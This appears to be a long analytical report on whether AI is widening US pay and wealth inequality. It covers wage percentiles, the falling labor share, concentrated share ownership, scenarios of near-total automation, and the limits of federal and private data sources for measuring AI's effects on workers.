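The history of low pay supports explanations other than technology. Between 1979 and 1987, real pay at the 10th percentile fell 16 percent while the median rose slightly. Congress left the minimum wage at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990, while inflation reduced its value. Computers probably did not lower the pay of cooks and cleaners that much so early. The rise in low-wage workers' pay after 2019 is also easier to explain by a shortage of workers than by a change in technology.

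The argument is weaker for the upper half of the distribution. P90/P50 kept rising until about 2015, and minimum wages have little effect on the gap between a lawyer and a median earner. The institute also calculates that the median wage would be 43 percent higher if it had kept pace with productivity since 1979. Weak bargaining power could explain that gap, but so could automation, by raising output while reducing workers' share of it.

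Katz explains much of the longer rise in inequality as a race between education and technology. If *w* is the ratio of graduates' pay to other workers' pay and *L* is the ratio of their numbers, a simplified version of his model is

ln *w* = *D* − (1/σ) × ln *L*

Here *D* is the relative demand for graduates, which new technology tends to raise, and σ measures how easily employers can substitute between graduates and other workers. Suppose σ is 2 and technology raises *D* by 0.03 a year. If the ratio of graduates to other workers grows by about 6 percent a year, graduates' relative pay stays the same. If the ratio grows by only 2 percent a year, their relative pay rises by about 2 percent a year, even though technology is advancing no faster.

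Growth in the supply of educated workers slowed. Average schooling rose by nearly 0.8 years per decade for Americans born between 1876 and 1951, but by only 0.27 years per decade for those born between 1951 and 1993. Since 2015, though, graduates' pay advantage has been flat, and Katz acknowledges that the model predicts too large an advantage for the 2020s. The flattening started seven years before ChatGPT was released, so a weak pay advantage today isn't necessarily a sign of AI.

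A third explanation is the state of the job market. In *The Chart that Explains Work in America*, Garcia and Glasner (2026) divide the years since 1982 into two long stagnations and three booms. They find that wage inequality rose sharply only during the stagnations, which lasted from late 1982 to 1996 and from the early 2000s to the mid-2010s. Nearly all broad wage growth of the past three decades came when unemployment stayed at or below 5 percent for at least three years.

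Companies rapidly adopted computers and the internet during the boom of the late 1990s, yet between 1996 and 2000 real pay rose 11 percent at the 10th percentile and 8 percent at the 90th. A strong job market can evidently outweigh a technology's tendency to widen pay gaps, at least for a few years.

A weaker job market is also a better explanation than AI for why low-paid workers lost their lead. Average monthly job growth fell from 168,000 in 2024 to 49,000 in 2025, and employers were hiring at about the same rate as in 2013. The Economic Policy Institute blames tariffs, deportations and federal layoffs, but doesn't test whether AI contributed to the slowdown. Much of the lowest-paid work, such as cooking and cleaning, is among the least exposed to AI, so any harm from AI to these workers would have to be indirect.

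Job switching, which drove the earlier gains, still brings larger raises. In August 2026, the Atlanta Fed put the median raise at 5.0 percent for people who had changed jobs and 3.6 percent for those who hadn't. When few employers are hiring, fewer low-paid workers can get the larger raise by switching jobs.

Real pay fell during 2026 for a different reason. Pay was still rising by about 4 percent a year in the Atlanta Fed's tracker, but inflation had caught up with it. Equitable Growth links the rise in inflation to the war with Iran. Garcia and Glasner point out that unemployment stayed low while real wages fell, so a weak job market can't be the whole explanation.

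The Economic Policy Institute plays down technology as a cause of low wages, but its recent article *A hot economy for billionaires, but not for everyone else* calls AI the main source of current economic strength and says the rewards are going to "the billionaire class". The two positions are compatible because billionaires get most of their gains from the companies they own rather than from wages.

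## Income from owning capital

A winner-take-all outcome might not show up in wage data at all, because the winners may get their money as owners. Suppose an insurance company makes $2 million a year in profit, and investors value it at 20 times its profit, or $40 million. AI then raises the profit to $3 million without changing anyone's pay. Wage statistics stay the same, but the company earns $1 million more a year for its owners, and their shares are worth $20 million more if investors still value it at 20 times its profit.

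The extra $1 million in profit is income, so it lowers the labor share. The $20 million is a capital gain, meaning a rise in the value of something people already own. It turns into cash only if they sell, and it doesn't affect the labor share.

### The labor share

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the labor share, which counts benefits as well as wages, at 52.8 percent for US nonfarm businesses in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In the third quarter the share was 1.6 percent (a little under one percentage point) lower than a year before, according to the bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026).

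A broader measure divides employees' pay and benefits by the income of the whole economy, including government. This share was 49.6 percent in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees get less than half, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026).

Some of the income that these figures count as capital income is pay for work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics can't observe how much of a self-employed person's income comes from labor, so it assumes their work earns the same per hour as that of employees in their sector. If employees average $45 an hour, a dentist who makes $300 an hour from an unincorporated practice adds $45 to labor income and $255 to capital income for each hour worked.

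The labor share can also fall without pay falling. Over the year to the second quarter of 2026, output per hour rose 2.2 percent while real hourly compensation was roughly flat, down 0.1 percent, so the productivity gains did not go to workers' pay.

### How much of the fall came before AI

Most of the decline in the labor share came before generative AI. The share was 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. *Capital versus Labor Share of Income* (Jayakumar, 2026) quotes the economist Loukas Karabarbounis, who found that by 2022 workers' share of US income was already at its lowest since the Great Depression. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalization among the causes.

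*Shares of gross domestic income* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026) gives a more precise timeline, with annual figures for the broader measure. The last row adds the third-quarter figure.

| Period | Employees' share of income | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 53.0% | |
| 2022 | 51.7% | −1.3 points |
| 2023 | 51.5% | −0.2 |
| 2024 | 51.4% | −0.1 |
| 2025 | 50.9% | −0.5 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 49.6% | −1.3 |

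The share fell sharply in 2022, a year that was almost over when ChatGPT was released. It then barely moved for two years. The drop since 2024 is fast enough to need a separate explanation, and it does coincide with the AI boom.

Rising prices account for much of the fall in the labor share, which equals hourly compensation divided by output per hour times the price of output. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, hourly compensation in the business sector rose 3.5 percent, output per hour rose 2.1 percent and the price of output rose 4.7 percent. These figures imply that the labor share fell about 3 percent. Revised data from November show a smaller fall of 1.8 percent for nonfarm businesses. The notable change is that prices rose faster than pay, since productivity growth of 2.1 percent is about the average since 1947.

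Lichtenberg reports that Michael Gapen of Morgan Stanley reached a similar conclusion about profits. Nonfinancial companies' profits jumped by $400.9 billion in the second quarter because they raised prices while their costs per unit barely changed. Gapen doubted that this could last. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, says that the productivity gains behind record profit margins largely predate the AI boom. He attributes these gains to a decade of ordinary automation, cautious hiring and capital spending.

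Other sources give AI a larger role. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, attributes part of the recent fall to AI adoption, and PIMCO's *The AI Driven Productivity Tide May Not Lift All Boats* argues that productivity gains from AI are going to profits rather than wages. The ordinary pace of productivity growth doesn't completely refute these claims, because chipmakers can profit from selling AI equipment long before it makes their customers more productive.

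AI is probably adding to capital's share of income, but so are several things unrelated to it. Baker (2026) reports in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* that after-tax profits reached 12.2 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in the third quarter, up from 5.8 percent in 2000. Between 2019 and mid-2026, profits rose 303 percent in computers and electronics and 270 percent in the information industry, but they also rose 292 percent in chemicals, which includes drugs, and 590 percent in fossil fuels.

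### Who owns the shares

The top fifth of earners hold 87 percent of the shares and mutual funds that US households own directly, according to the Morgan Stanley analysis that Lichtenberg describes. Their holdings are worth $49.8 trillion, six times the $8.3 trillion they earn from work in a year. The bottom two fifths own $1.7 trillion, slightly less than one year of their pay. If all these figures use the same definition, the remaining two fifths own about 10 percent of the total.

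AI already has a large effect on the value of these holdings. The bank's strategists expect AI-related companies to account for nearly 40 percent of earnings growth at large US companies this year and next. Household wealth rose by roughly $21 trillion between early 2024 and early 2026, and half of the increase came from directly held shares.

The 87 percent figure probably overstates the concentration somewhat, since it leaves out what pension funds own on workers' behalf. It also combines people who own very different amounts. Households over 55 hold 79 percent of directly owned shares, so a 30-year-old consultant can be in the top fifth of earners and own almost none.

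The top 1 percent of US households by total wealth held 31.7 percent of the country's wealth, or $55 trillion, in the third quarter of 2025, according to Federal Reserve data reported in Bloomberg's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026). That was nearly as much as the bottom 90 percent held, which implies that the top tenth had about two thirds. Barr, also using Federal Reserve data, puts the top tenth's share at 59 percent, the top 0.1 percent's at 15 percent and the bottom half's at less than 3 percent. A difference of a few quarters can't explain the gap between the two figures for the top tenth.

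The top tenth is very unequal. With about 135 million US households, Bloomberg's figures work out to an average of around $40 million per household in the top 1 percent and $5 million in the next 9 percent.

Wealth inequality leveled off in the late 2010s and early 2020s but has since risen, which Bloomberg attributes mainly to three years of stock market gains while home values lagged. Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, argues that AI will do more harm in these conditions than it would have in the 1950s or 1960s, when taxes were more progressive and antitrust policy was stronger.

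### Can a portfolio make up for lost pay?

Morgan Stanley calculates that a top-earning household's portfolio has to rise 4 percent to offset a 1 percent loss of labor income. The 4 percent figure looks too high at first. One percent of the top fifth's labor income is $83 billion, which a 0.17 percent gain on the group's $49.8 trillion in portfolios would cover. A 4 percent gain is about $2 trillion, or 24 times the loss.

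The bank is probably comparing a lasting loss of pay with a one-time gain, or comparing their effects on spending. If households spend about 4 cents a year out of each dollar of gains, a $2 trillion gain supports $80 billion of spending a year, close to the $83 billion of lost pay.

For someone who earns $200,000 and owns $1.2 million in shares, a 1 percent pay cut costs $2,000 a year. A 4 percent gain in the shares would nearly offset that, since it adds $48,000, enough to support about $1,900 a year in spending. But the shares would have to gain 40 percent to offset a 10 percent pay cut, and grow fivefold to offset losing the job for good.

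Most people in the top fifth own less than six times their pay, because a few very large portfolios raise the average. Someone who earns $200,000 and owns $200,000 in shares would need a 24 percent gain to offset a 1 percent pay cut. Shares protect affluent professionals against slower raises, but only the wealthiest could live on their portfolios if they lost their jobs to AI.

### Paper gains can reverse

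Capital gains can also disappear without any change in profits. If investors decide that the insurance company is worth 15 times its $3 million annual profit instead of 20, its value drops from $60 million to $45 million, and the owners lose three quarters of their $20 million gain.

The AI boom has pushed up share prices enough to raise fears of a bubble. In *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, Mitra and Rapach (2026) consider falls of 25, 35 and 50 percent in the S&P 500. If the top fifth's holdings fell 25 percent in value, the group would lose about $12.5 trillion, or one and a half times what it earns from work in a year.

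Neither the Census Bureau nor the Bureau of Economic Analysis counts capital gains in its figures for household income, so a boom or crash in asset prices would not show up in them. But paper gains have allowed some older workers to retire, according to the J.P. Morgan strategist David Kelly. They also encourage people to spend more even when their income hasn't changed, which economists call the wealth effect. Axios' *Wall Street is wary of stocks beating the economy* (2025) cites an estimate from Moody's that the wealthy account for half of consumer spending.

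A crash could therefore hurt people who own no shares. Mitra and Rapach project substantial cuts in consumer spending in their scenarios. Shop and restaurant workers could lose their jobs in the crash after gaining little from the boom.

Ownership would probably stay concentrated even after a crash, because the top tenth of households do most of the saving. In Kelly's figures, the top tenth save 33 percent of their after-tax income and everyone else saves 2 percent. If the top tenth receive half of all after-tax income, they do about 94 percent of the saving.

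### If AI could do nearly all work

According to a more extreme argument, advanced AI would drastically reduce wages and send almost all income to owners of capital. Economists such as Anton Korinek and Philip Trammell have studied versions of it in formal models, and Inference Magazine's *Will there be extreme inequality from AI?* gives a sceptical account for general readers. The argument has four steps.

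1. AI and robots become able to do every task at least as well as people can.
2. No employer will then pay a person more than a machine costs. If a machine does an hour's work for $5, a $30 wage falls toward $5.
3. Machines can help to build more machines, so their number can grow much faster than the number of workers.
4. Owners of machines collect a growing part of the payments for work. If people supply 100 units of work and machines supply 900, at the same price per unit, people get 10 percent of the payments. If machines supply 9,900 units, people get 1 percent.

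The argument holds only if machines are perfect substitutes for people in both physical and mental work. They must also cost less than workers, since a robot that costs $50 an hour won't replace a person paid $30. Most people would end up poor only if ownership also stayed concentrated and governments did nothing to change the result. If all income came from capital at the same rate of return, it would be distributed the same way as wealth, and the bottom half of households would get less than 3 percent of it.

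Step 2 causes the fall in wages. Step 4 alone doesn't make workers poorer, because even a tiny share of a vast economy could provide a good living.

### Falling prices and competition

If cheap machines pushed wages down, they would also make goods cheaper, which would offset part of the loss. Suppose labor makes up 53 percent of the cost of what people buy, its cost falls from $30 to $5 an hour, and companies pass on the whole saving. Prices then fall 44 percent, so $5 buys what about $9 used to, and real pay is still down 70 percent. Lower prices would fully protect workers only if everything else that goes into production, such as land, energy and equipment, also became cheaper by five sixths. Machines might lower the cost of equipment that much, but they can't increase the supply of land.

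How much of the saving reaches customers depends on competition both among the companies that sell AI and among those that use it.

| Competition among AI providers | Competition among firms that use AI | Who gets most of the $25 saved per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak or strong | Owners of AI companies |
| Strong | Weak | Owners of the firms that use AI |
| Strong | Strong | Customers |

Atkinson replies that AI companies must compete for customers, but this concerns only the first column. Even that competition weakens in Barr's concentration scenario, which draws on work by Korinek and Jai Vipra. Competition among the companies that use AI matters just as much, and recent evidence on it is discouraging. According to Gapen, companies raised their prices in the second quarter of 2026 while their costs hardly changed.

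Roytburg describes a more hopeful precedent from the 1990s, when a few technology companies made the early gains, but cheap software then spread through the economy and wages rose. Roytburg sees no guarantee that AI will follow the same timetable, because the AI boom requires unusually large amounts of capital.

Strong competition lowers prices for customers, but it also makes AI cheaper, which reduces the wages of workers whom AI can replace, as in Jackson and Kanik's model. These workers may lose far more in pay than they save as customers.

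### Work that people might keep

Another reply is that machines will never be perfect substitutes for people. Inference Magazine expects people to keep some work because they have local knowledge that AI lacks, because customers value human contact and because somebody has to be legally responsible when things go wrong. It also expects bureaucracies to invent jobs and voters to press governments to protect them. Until robots are good enough, people would also do nearly all physical work. If AI made office work almost free, plumbing and nursing would limit how much the economy could produce, and pay for them would rise.

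Even a small amount of work that only humans can do could support high pay. Suppose national income is 100 and workers get 53 of it. If automation raises real income to 500, and people spend a fifth of that on work only humans can do, workers get 100. Their income nearly doubles, even though their share falls from 53 to 20 percent.

The US labor share has fallen by 11 points since 2000, a period when machines were nowhere near replacing people in general. That makes it hard to accept Inference Magazine's stronger claim that workers will keep about the same share of income for as long as their labor complements capital, as happened after the mechanization of the 1800s.

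Its examples include motor racing, sports and chess, where audiences prefer human performers, but these are superstar markets like those Rosen described, in which a few champions earn most of the money. Care work and teaching would spread income among many more people. Most workers' incomes would therefore depend on which kinds of human work customers still want, as well as on how much they spend.

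### A fifth of earners or a small group of owners

A rough calculation can test whether a shift from pay to profits would enrich the whole top fifth. Suppose 10 percent of national income moves from pay to capital, everyone's pay falls by the same percentage, and owners receive the new profits in proportion to the shares they hold. The top fifth receive about half of all pay and hold 87 percent of shares. The top 1 percent received 14.6 percent of all pay in 2021.

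The result depends on how many of those shares the top 1 percent own. They hold 32 percent of total wealth, which is a cautious guess for their portion of the shares because middle-class wealth is mostly in homes. The table also shows results for 50 percent. Its figures are in percentage points of national income.

| Group | Pay lost | Net change if the top 1 percent own 32% of shares | Net change if they own 50% |
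|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 percent | −1.5 | +1.7 | +3.5 |
| Next 19 percent | −3.5 | +2.0 | +0.2 |
| Lower four fifths | −5.0 | −3.7 | −3.7 |

The lower four fifths lose in both cases, as the top-20-percent thesis predicts, unless economic growth offsets their losses. But outcomes within the top fifth differ too much to treat it as a single group of winners. In the first case, the average household in the top 1 percent gains about 16 times as much as the average household in the next 19 percent. In the second, the next 19 percent barely break even, and they would do worse if AI reduced professionals' pay more than other people's.

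The calculation mixes rankings by pay, income and wealth, so its exact numbers don't matter much. Still, the evidence on ownership favors a forecast like Hinton's, in which profits make a few people much richer, over one in which the top fifth of earners pull away together. Among the next 19 percent, the likely winners are older households that already have large portfolios. Younger professionals, who have high salaries but few shares, could easily lose out.

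## What US data can and cannot show

The main US sources on pay differ partly because each leaves out different people and different kinds of income. For example, the website Wagedex lists two official medians for annual pay, $50,980 in the federal survey of employers for May 2025 and about $64,064 in the household survey for the third quarter of 2026. The household figure is higher mainly because it leaves out part-time workers.

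### The federal survey of employers

Most of the occupation counts in earlier sections come from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics survey (OEWS), which covers about 830 occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Notes for May 2025 OEWS Estimates* give a response rate of 66 percent among the 1.1 million workplaces in the sample. The results take about a year to appear.

For each occupation, the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes average pay and pay at the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. Raises for people above the 90th percentile therefore affect only the average. The Bureau also withholds any percentile that falls in the top pay bracket on its survey form, according to its *Percentile Wages*. An unofficial guide, *How BLS measures wages*, puts the start of that bracket at $239,200 for May 2024, which is less than the median pay for some kinds of physician.

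The survey leaves out the self-employed and partners in unincorporated firms. For example, it omits a law partner who takes a share of the firm's profits but includes the firm's salaried associates. It counts commissions and tips as pay, but not overtime or any bonus that doesn't depend on output.

The most serious problem for research on AI is that each year's estimates pool six rounds of the survey, collected over three years. The May 2024 and May 2025 estimates share four of their six rounds. The change between them comes from replacing the two oldest rounds with two new ones, so it resembles an average yearly change over three years.

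If call centers with 60 service representatives per 100 employees suddenly cut that to 48 in early 2025, a simple average of the six rounds would be 58 in May 2025, 54 a year later and 50 the year after that. It wouldn't reach 48 until 2028. The Bureau's actual method updates each workplace's total employment and adjusts older wages to the current date, but its information on the mix of occupations still comes partly from old rounds. A recent collapse would therefore look gradual, and the 4.8 percent fall in customer service jobs between May 2024 and May 2025 could include losses from before 2024.

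An archived version of the Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions* warned that pooling makes the survey less useful for studying change over time. *OEWS Wages*, a guide from California's employment agency (EDD), adds that changes in methods and occupation codes make years hard to compare.

### The monthly household survey

The Current Population Survey (CPS) supplies the unemployment rate and much of the evidence on wage gaps. It covers about 60,000 eligible households, and its main results appear within weeks. Interviewers contact each household for four months, stop for eight, then return for four more. The Atlanta Fed compares pay in the fourth and eighth interviews, which are a year apart. The survey can't track anyone's pay for more than a year.

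The Census Bureau hides high earners' exact pay in the records it releases to protect their privacy. It used to hide weekly pay above $2,884.61, a ceiling that dated from 1998, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Stagnant topcode thresholds threaten data reliability for the highest earners*. In April 2023 it began phasing in a new rule that hides the top 3 percent of earnings each month, and the rule has covered everyone since April 2024.

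The Census Bureau applies the 3 percent rule separately to weekly and hourly pay. In April 2024, the highest visible weekly pay was over $4,000, while the highest visible hourly pay was just over $55, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Pause and Resumption of Wage Growth Tracker* (2024). Under the old ceiling, hourly pay was visible up to about $72 for someone working 40 hours. Researchers can therefore see more about the pay of highly paid salaried workers than before, but less about that of highly paid hourly workers.

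The Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance of Hourly Earnings* explains that the records list each hourly worker above the ceiling at the average wage of the top 3 percent. This preserves the group's total pay but hides anyone who earns far more than the rest. Suppose three such workers earn $60, $70 and $110 an hour. All three appear in the data at $80. If the best-paid one gets a raise to $200, all three appear at $110, so one person's gain looks like a 37.5 percent raise for the whole group.

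The share of households responding to the survey fell from 87 percent in 2015 to 69 percent in 2025, according to *Federal Statistics* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from 2,100 twenty years ago, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Report to the Appropriations Committees* (2026). In April 2025 the Bureau relaxed its precision standard, so the survey now has to be able to detect a monthly change of 0.3 percentage points in the unemployment rate, instead of 0.2.

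Low response rates distort survey results more when the people who drop out differ from those who stay. The studies that GAO reviewed found little bias in the unemployment rate, but none covered years after 2021. The bias may be larger for income. Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys* cites a study that linked the survey to tax records and found that nonresponse has made incomes look too high since 2020. The Census Bureau has released adjusted weights to correct this.

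Interviewers never carried out the October 2025 household survey because of the federal shutdown, so neither October 2025 nor October 2026 can be compared with the year before. *More than Missing Data* (Miller and Pitts, 2026) found that households that joined the survey after the shutdown have been less willing to respond than earlier trends predicted. Households that joined before it have kept the overall response rate up, but the last of them leave the survey by January 2027. The paper also cites research showing that people without jobs are more likely to miss later interviews. A study that matches people's responses a year apart can therefore lose some of those whom AI has hurt most.

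### The American Community Survey

The American Community Survey has a much larger sample than the CPS, which makes it better for studying small occupations. It includes the self-employed and covers investment income as well as pay. But it doesn't follow the same people from year to year, so it can't show whether a particular worker gained or lost.

The survey is also slow. People are interviewed throughout the year about their income over the previous 12 months, so answers collected in 2025 include some pay from early 2024, and the results come out in 2026. The Census Bureau hides very high incomes in these records too.

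### Government pay and tax records

Employers report each worker's pay every quarter to state unemployment insurance programs, and the Census Bureau links these reports into job histories. The programs cover about 97 percent of employment, according to GAO. Researchers can use these records to follow people between employers and through periods without pay, which makes the records well suited to testing whether the lower four fifths of workers are losing out.

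The records generally don't include occupations and rarely include hours, so a cut in hourly pay looks the same as a shorter week. Someone who leaves a job to freelance appears to earn nothing. Only approved researchers can use the individual records. The employment data in Lee Tucker's 2026 study of young workers ran only to about mid-2025.

Social Security earnings records, the source for *Firming Up Inequality*, have no ceiling, include bonuses and can cover a person's whole career. But they don't include occupations, and only averages and national tables are public. The Social Security average for 2025 was $69,862 and the OEWS average for May of that year was $69,770, but the match is largely a coincidence. Social Security counts what people earned over the year, while OEWS annual figures are mostly hourly wages multiplied by 2,080 hours.

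Tax returns also cover dividends, business profits and gains from selling assets, so they can show whether owners of capital are gaining. They leave out gains on unsold shares, and detailed statistics take around two years to appear. Married couples usually file together, so one return can combine a lawyer's salary with a teacher's. Filers describe their occupation in their own words, and nobody checks it.

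### Income by fifth

The Bureau of Economic Analysis combines surveys, tax totals and administrative records to estimate how much of the nation's income goes to each fifth of households. In June 2026 it began publishing an inflation rate for each tenth of households by income. These rates could show whether rising prices have fully offset raises for poorer households, which a single national rate can hide.

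The estimates for 2024 are still provisional, and those for 2025 are experimental. They don't track individual households or include occupations, so they can show that the top fifth gained, but not which workers were in it or whether AI was responsible.

### Private payroll data and AI use

ADP's payroll records combine occupation, age, employer and base pay, and are available within months. Brookings notes that the CPS sample is too small to study narrow age groups at each level of AI exposure, as researchers did with ADP's data. But ADP decides who can use its records, and workers drop out of the data when they move to an employer that isn't an ADP client.

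None of these sources records how much an individual worker uses AI. The federal government mainly tracks adoption by asking businesses whether they use AI. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Tawil (2026) points out that a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how a company uses AI or how much. A firm with one chatbot subscription can give the same answer as a firm that uses AI agents to run its customer service. Tawil adds that companies such as Anthropic and the payments firm Ramp publish more detail, but they have their own interests and their data are incomplete.

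### What each source can test

| Source | Top fifth's share rises | Other four fifths' real pay falls | Winners are elite workers or owners | AI is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OEWS | Weakly; little detail on top pay | Partly; different workers each year | Employees only | Partly, by comparing occupations |
| CPS | Partly; hides top pay | Yes, for up to a year | Mostly workers | Partly; small samples |
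| American Community Survey | Partly; hides top incomes | Partly; different people each year | Partly | Partly, by comparing occupations |
| Linked employer records | Yes, for pay | Yes | Workers only | Weakly; no occupations |
| Social Security records | Yes, for pay | Yes | Workers only | No |
| Tax data | Yes | Partly; returns often combine couples | Yes | No |
| Income-by-fifth accounts | Yes | Partly; income rather than pay | Partly | No |
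| Private payroll data | No; clients only | Partly; clients only | Workers only | Partly; no individual AI use |

The sources that are strongest on the first three claims are the weakest on the fourth. Comparing sources can't show whether the people who gained in one are the AI users in another.

### One occupation: software developers

Suppose AI doubles the year-end bonuses of the best-paid 1 percent of US software developers, while the other 99 percent take a 3 percent pay cut. No existing data source would show all of this winner-take-all pattern.

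OEWS excludes bonuses, so every published wage percentile for developers would eventually fall 3 percent. ADP's base pay data would also show only the cuts. Social Security records would include the bonuses, but researchers couldn't separate the developers from the accountants at the same company. Claude's usage logs would show a lot of coding, but not whether the best-paid developers used AI more than their colleagues.

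The Current Population Survey (CPS) includes too few software developers to measure pay among the top 1 percent of them. The United States has about 1.7 million developers, and each respondent represents about 3,500 people, so a typical month's sample includes around 490 developers. Only a quarter of them, or about 120, answer the pay questions that month. About one of those would be in the top 1 percent, and the Census Bureau would probably hide that person's exact pay.

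### A dataset that could settle the question

A dataset that could test all four claims would link records for the same people from several sources:

1. Uncapped annual pay from Social Security, from several years before ChatGPT to the present, with zeros for years without work.
2. Occupation and hours, which employers could add to their quarterly unemployment insurance reports.
3. AI use by each worker or team, including AI agents that work without a chat window, with the date it began.
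4. Business and investment income from tax returns.

Chen and Meng propose combining several years of data on each occupation with records of who uses AI, and using linked records of workers and employers to measure pay gaps within occupations. The Census Bureau records they suggest don't include workers' occupations, which would have to be added first.

The main comparison would sort people by their pay in 2022 into the lower four fifths, the next 19 percent and the top 1 percent. Within each group, researchers would match people in the same occupation, with similar pay histories, whose employers adopted AI at different times. Then, for each group,

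effect of AI = pay growth at early adopters − pay growth at later adopters

The calculation should assign people to the employer they had before AI arrived, even if they later lost that job. Otherwise a firm that fired its weakest workers would seem to have raised pay. Researchers would repeat the comparison for the years before 2022 to check that the two groups of workers weren't already diverging. They would also need to track each group's real pay.

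Sample size matters a great deal here. Suppose yearly changes in log pay have a standard deviation of 0.5, and half of developers work for early adopters. With *n* people in each half, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about

2.8 × 0.5 × √(2/*n*)

A full year of the CPS would include at most about 720 developers whose pay was recorded in both years, or 360 in each half. That sample could reliably detect only effects of 10 percent or more, about twice the pay gap that Azar and colleagues found in federal data. Linked records for all 1.7 million developers could detect an effect of 0.2 percent overall, or about 2 percent among the top 1 percent.

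Even this dataset wouldn't fully isolate AI's effect, because firms choose when to adopt AI, and early adopters may have been about to grow or cut staff anyway. It would help if some large employers introduced AI to randomly chosen teams first. New graduates who aren't hired have no earlier employer or pay to use as a baseline, so researchers would have to compare graduating classes instead.

### Proposals to collect better data

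The best-known federal bill would collect much less than this. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley announced in November 2025, would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI's effects on jobs every quarter, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025). The reports would cover layoffs, hiring, retraining and positions left unfilled because of AI, as National Law Review's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) explains. Counting unfilled positions is useful because hiring freezes seem to have hurt young workers more than layoffs have.

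Job counts without pay data can't show whether gains are going to the top fifth. The bill would also leave it to companies to decide which changes AI caused. Brookings warns that executives have a reason to exaggerate AI's role, since blaming AI for layoffs sounds better than admitting to over-hiring. A company worried about bad publicity might understate it. Fox News points out that small businesses could fall below the reporting threshold and that the Labor Department would need a way to verify the reports.

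New York's legislature passed a similar bill in June 2026. It would require annual reports from businesses with more than 50 employees (The Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). In August its sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). A bipartisan pair of US senators was pushing for better data on AI and work in July (Roll Call, *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts*, 2026).

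Tawil supports a proposal closer to the linked dataset. The Labor Department would explore partnerships with AI developers and with payroll and hiring companies. The published data would cover AI that businesses build into their own software, which surveys of chatbot users can miss. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan had already told the department to set up a research hub on AI and the workforce. A partnership could avoid requiring every employer to file new reports, but companies could withdraw or share only flattering data unless a law required them to take part.

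Improving even one survey is expensive, although Tawil argues that better data "costs little". The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that adding an online option to the CPS would cost about $60 million a year. That includes a separate test survey of 45,000 households a month for about 18 months, to check whether people answer differently online. The Bureau mentions measuring AI's effects on work only as an opportunity for a later redesign. Linking existing records might cost less than a new survey, but adding occupations and AI use to them would create work for employers.

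Privacy is a harder problem, because a file that combines someone's pay, employer, investments and AI use would be very sensitive. Workers might also fear that their employer could use the AI records to monitor them. The Census Bureau has some experience protecting linked data. *Releasing Earnings Distributions using Differential Privacy* (Foote, Machanavajjhala and McKinney, 2019) describes how the bureau publishes percentiles of graduates' earnings after adding random noise, which limits what anyone can learn about one person.

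Noise distorts figures for small groups the most. It might barely change the median for 1.7 million developers but make figures for the best-paid 1 percent in one state useless. Researchers could therefore use public tables to test whether most workers are losing, but they would probably need secure access to the original records to find a tiny group of winners.
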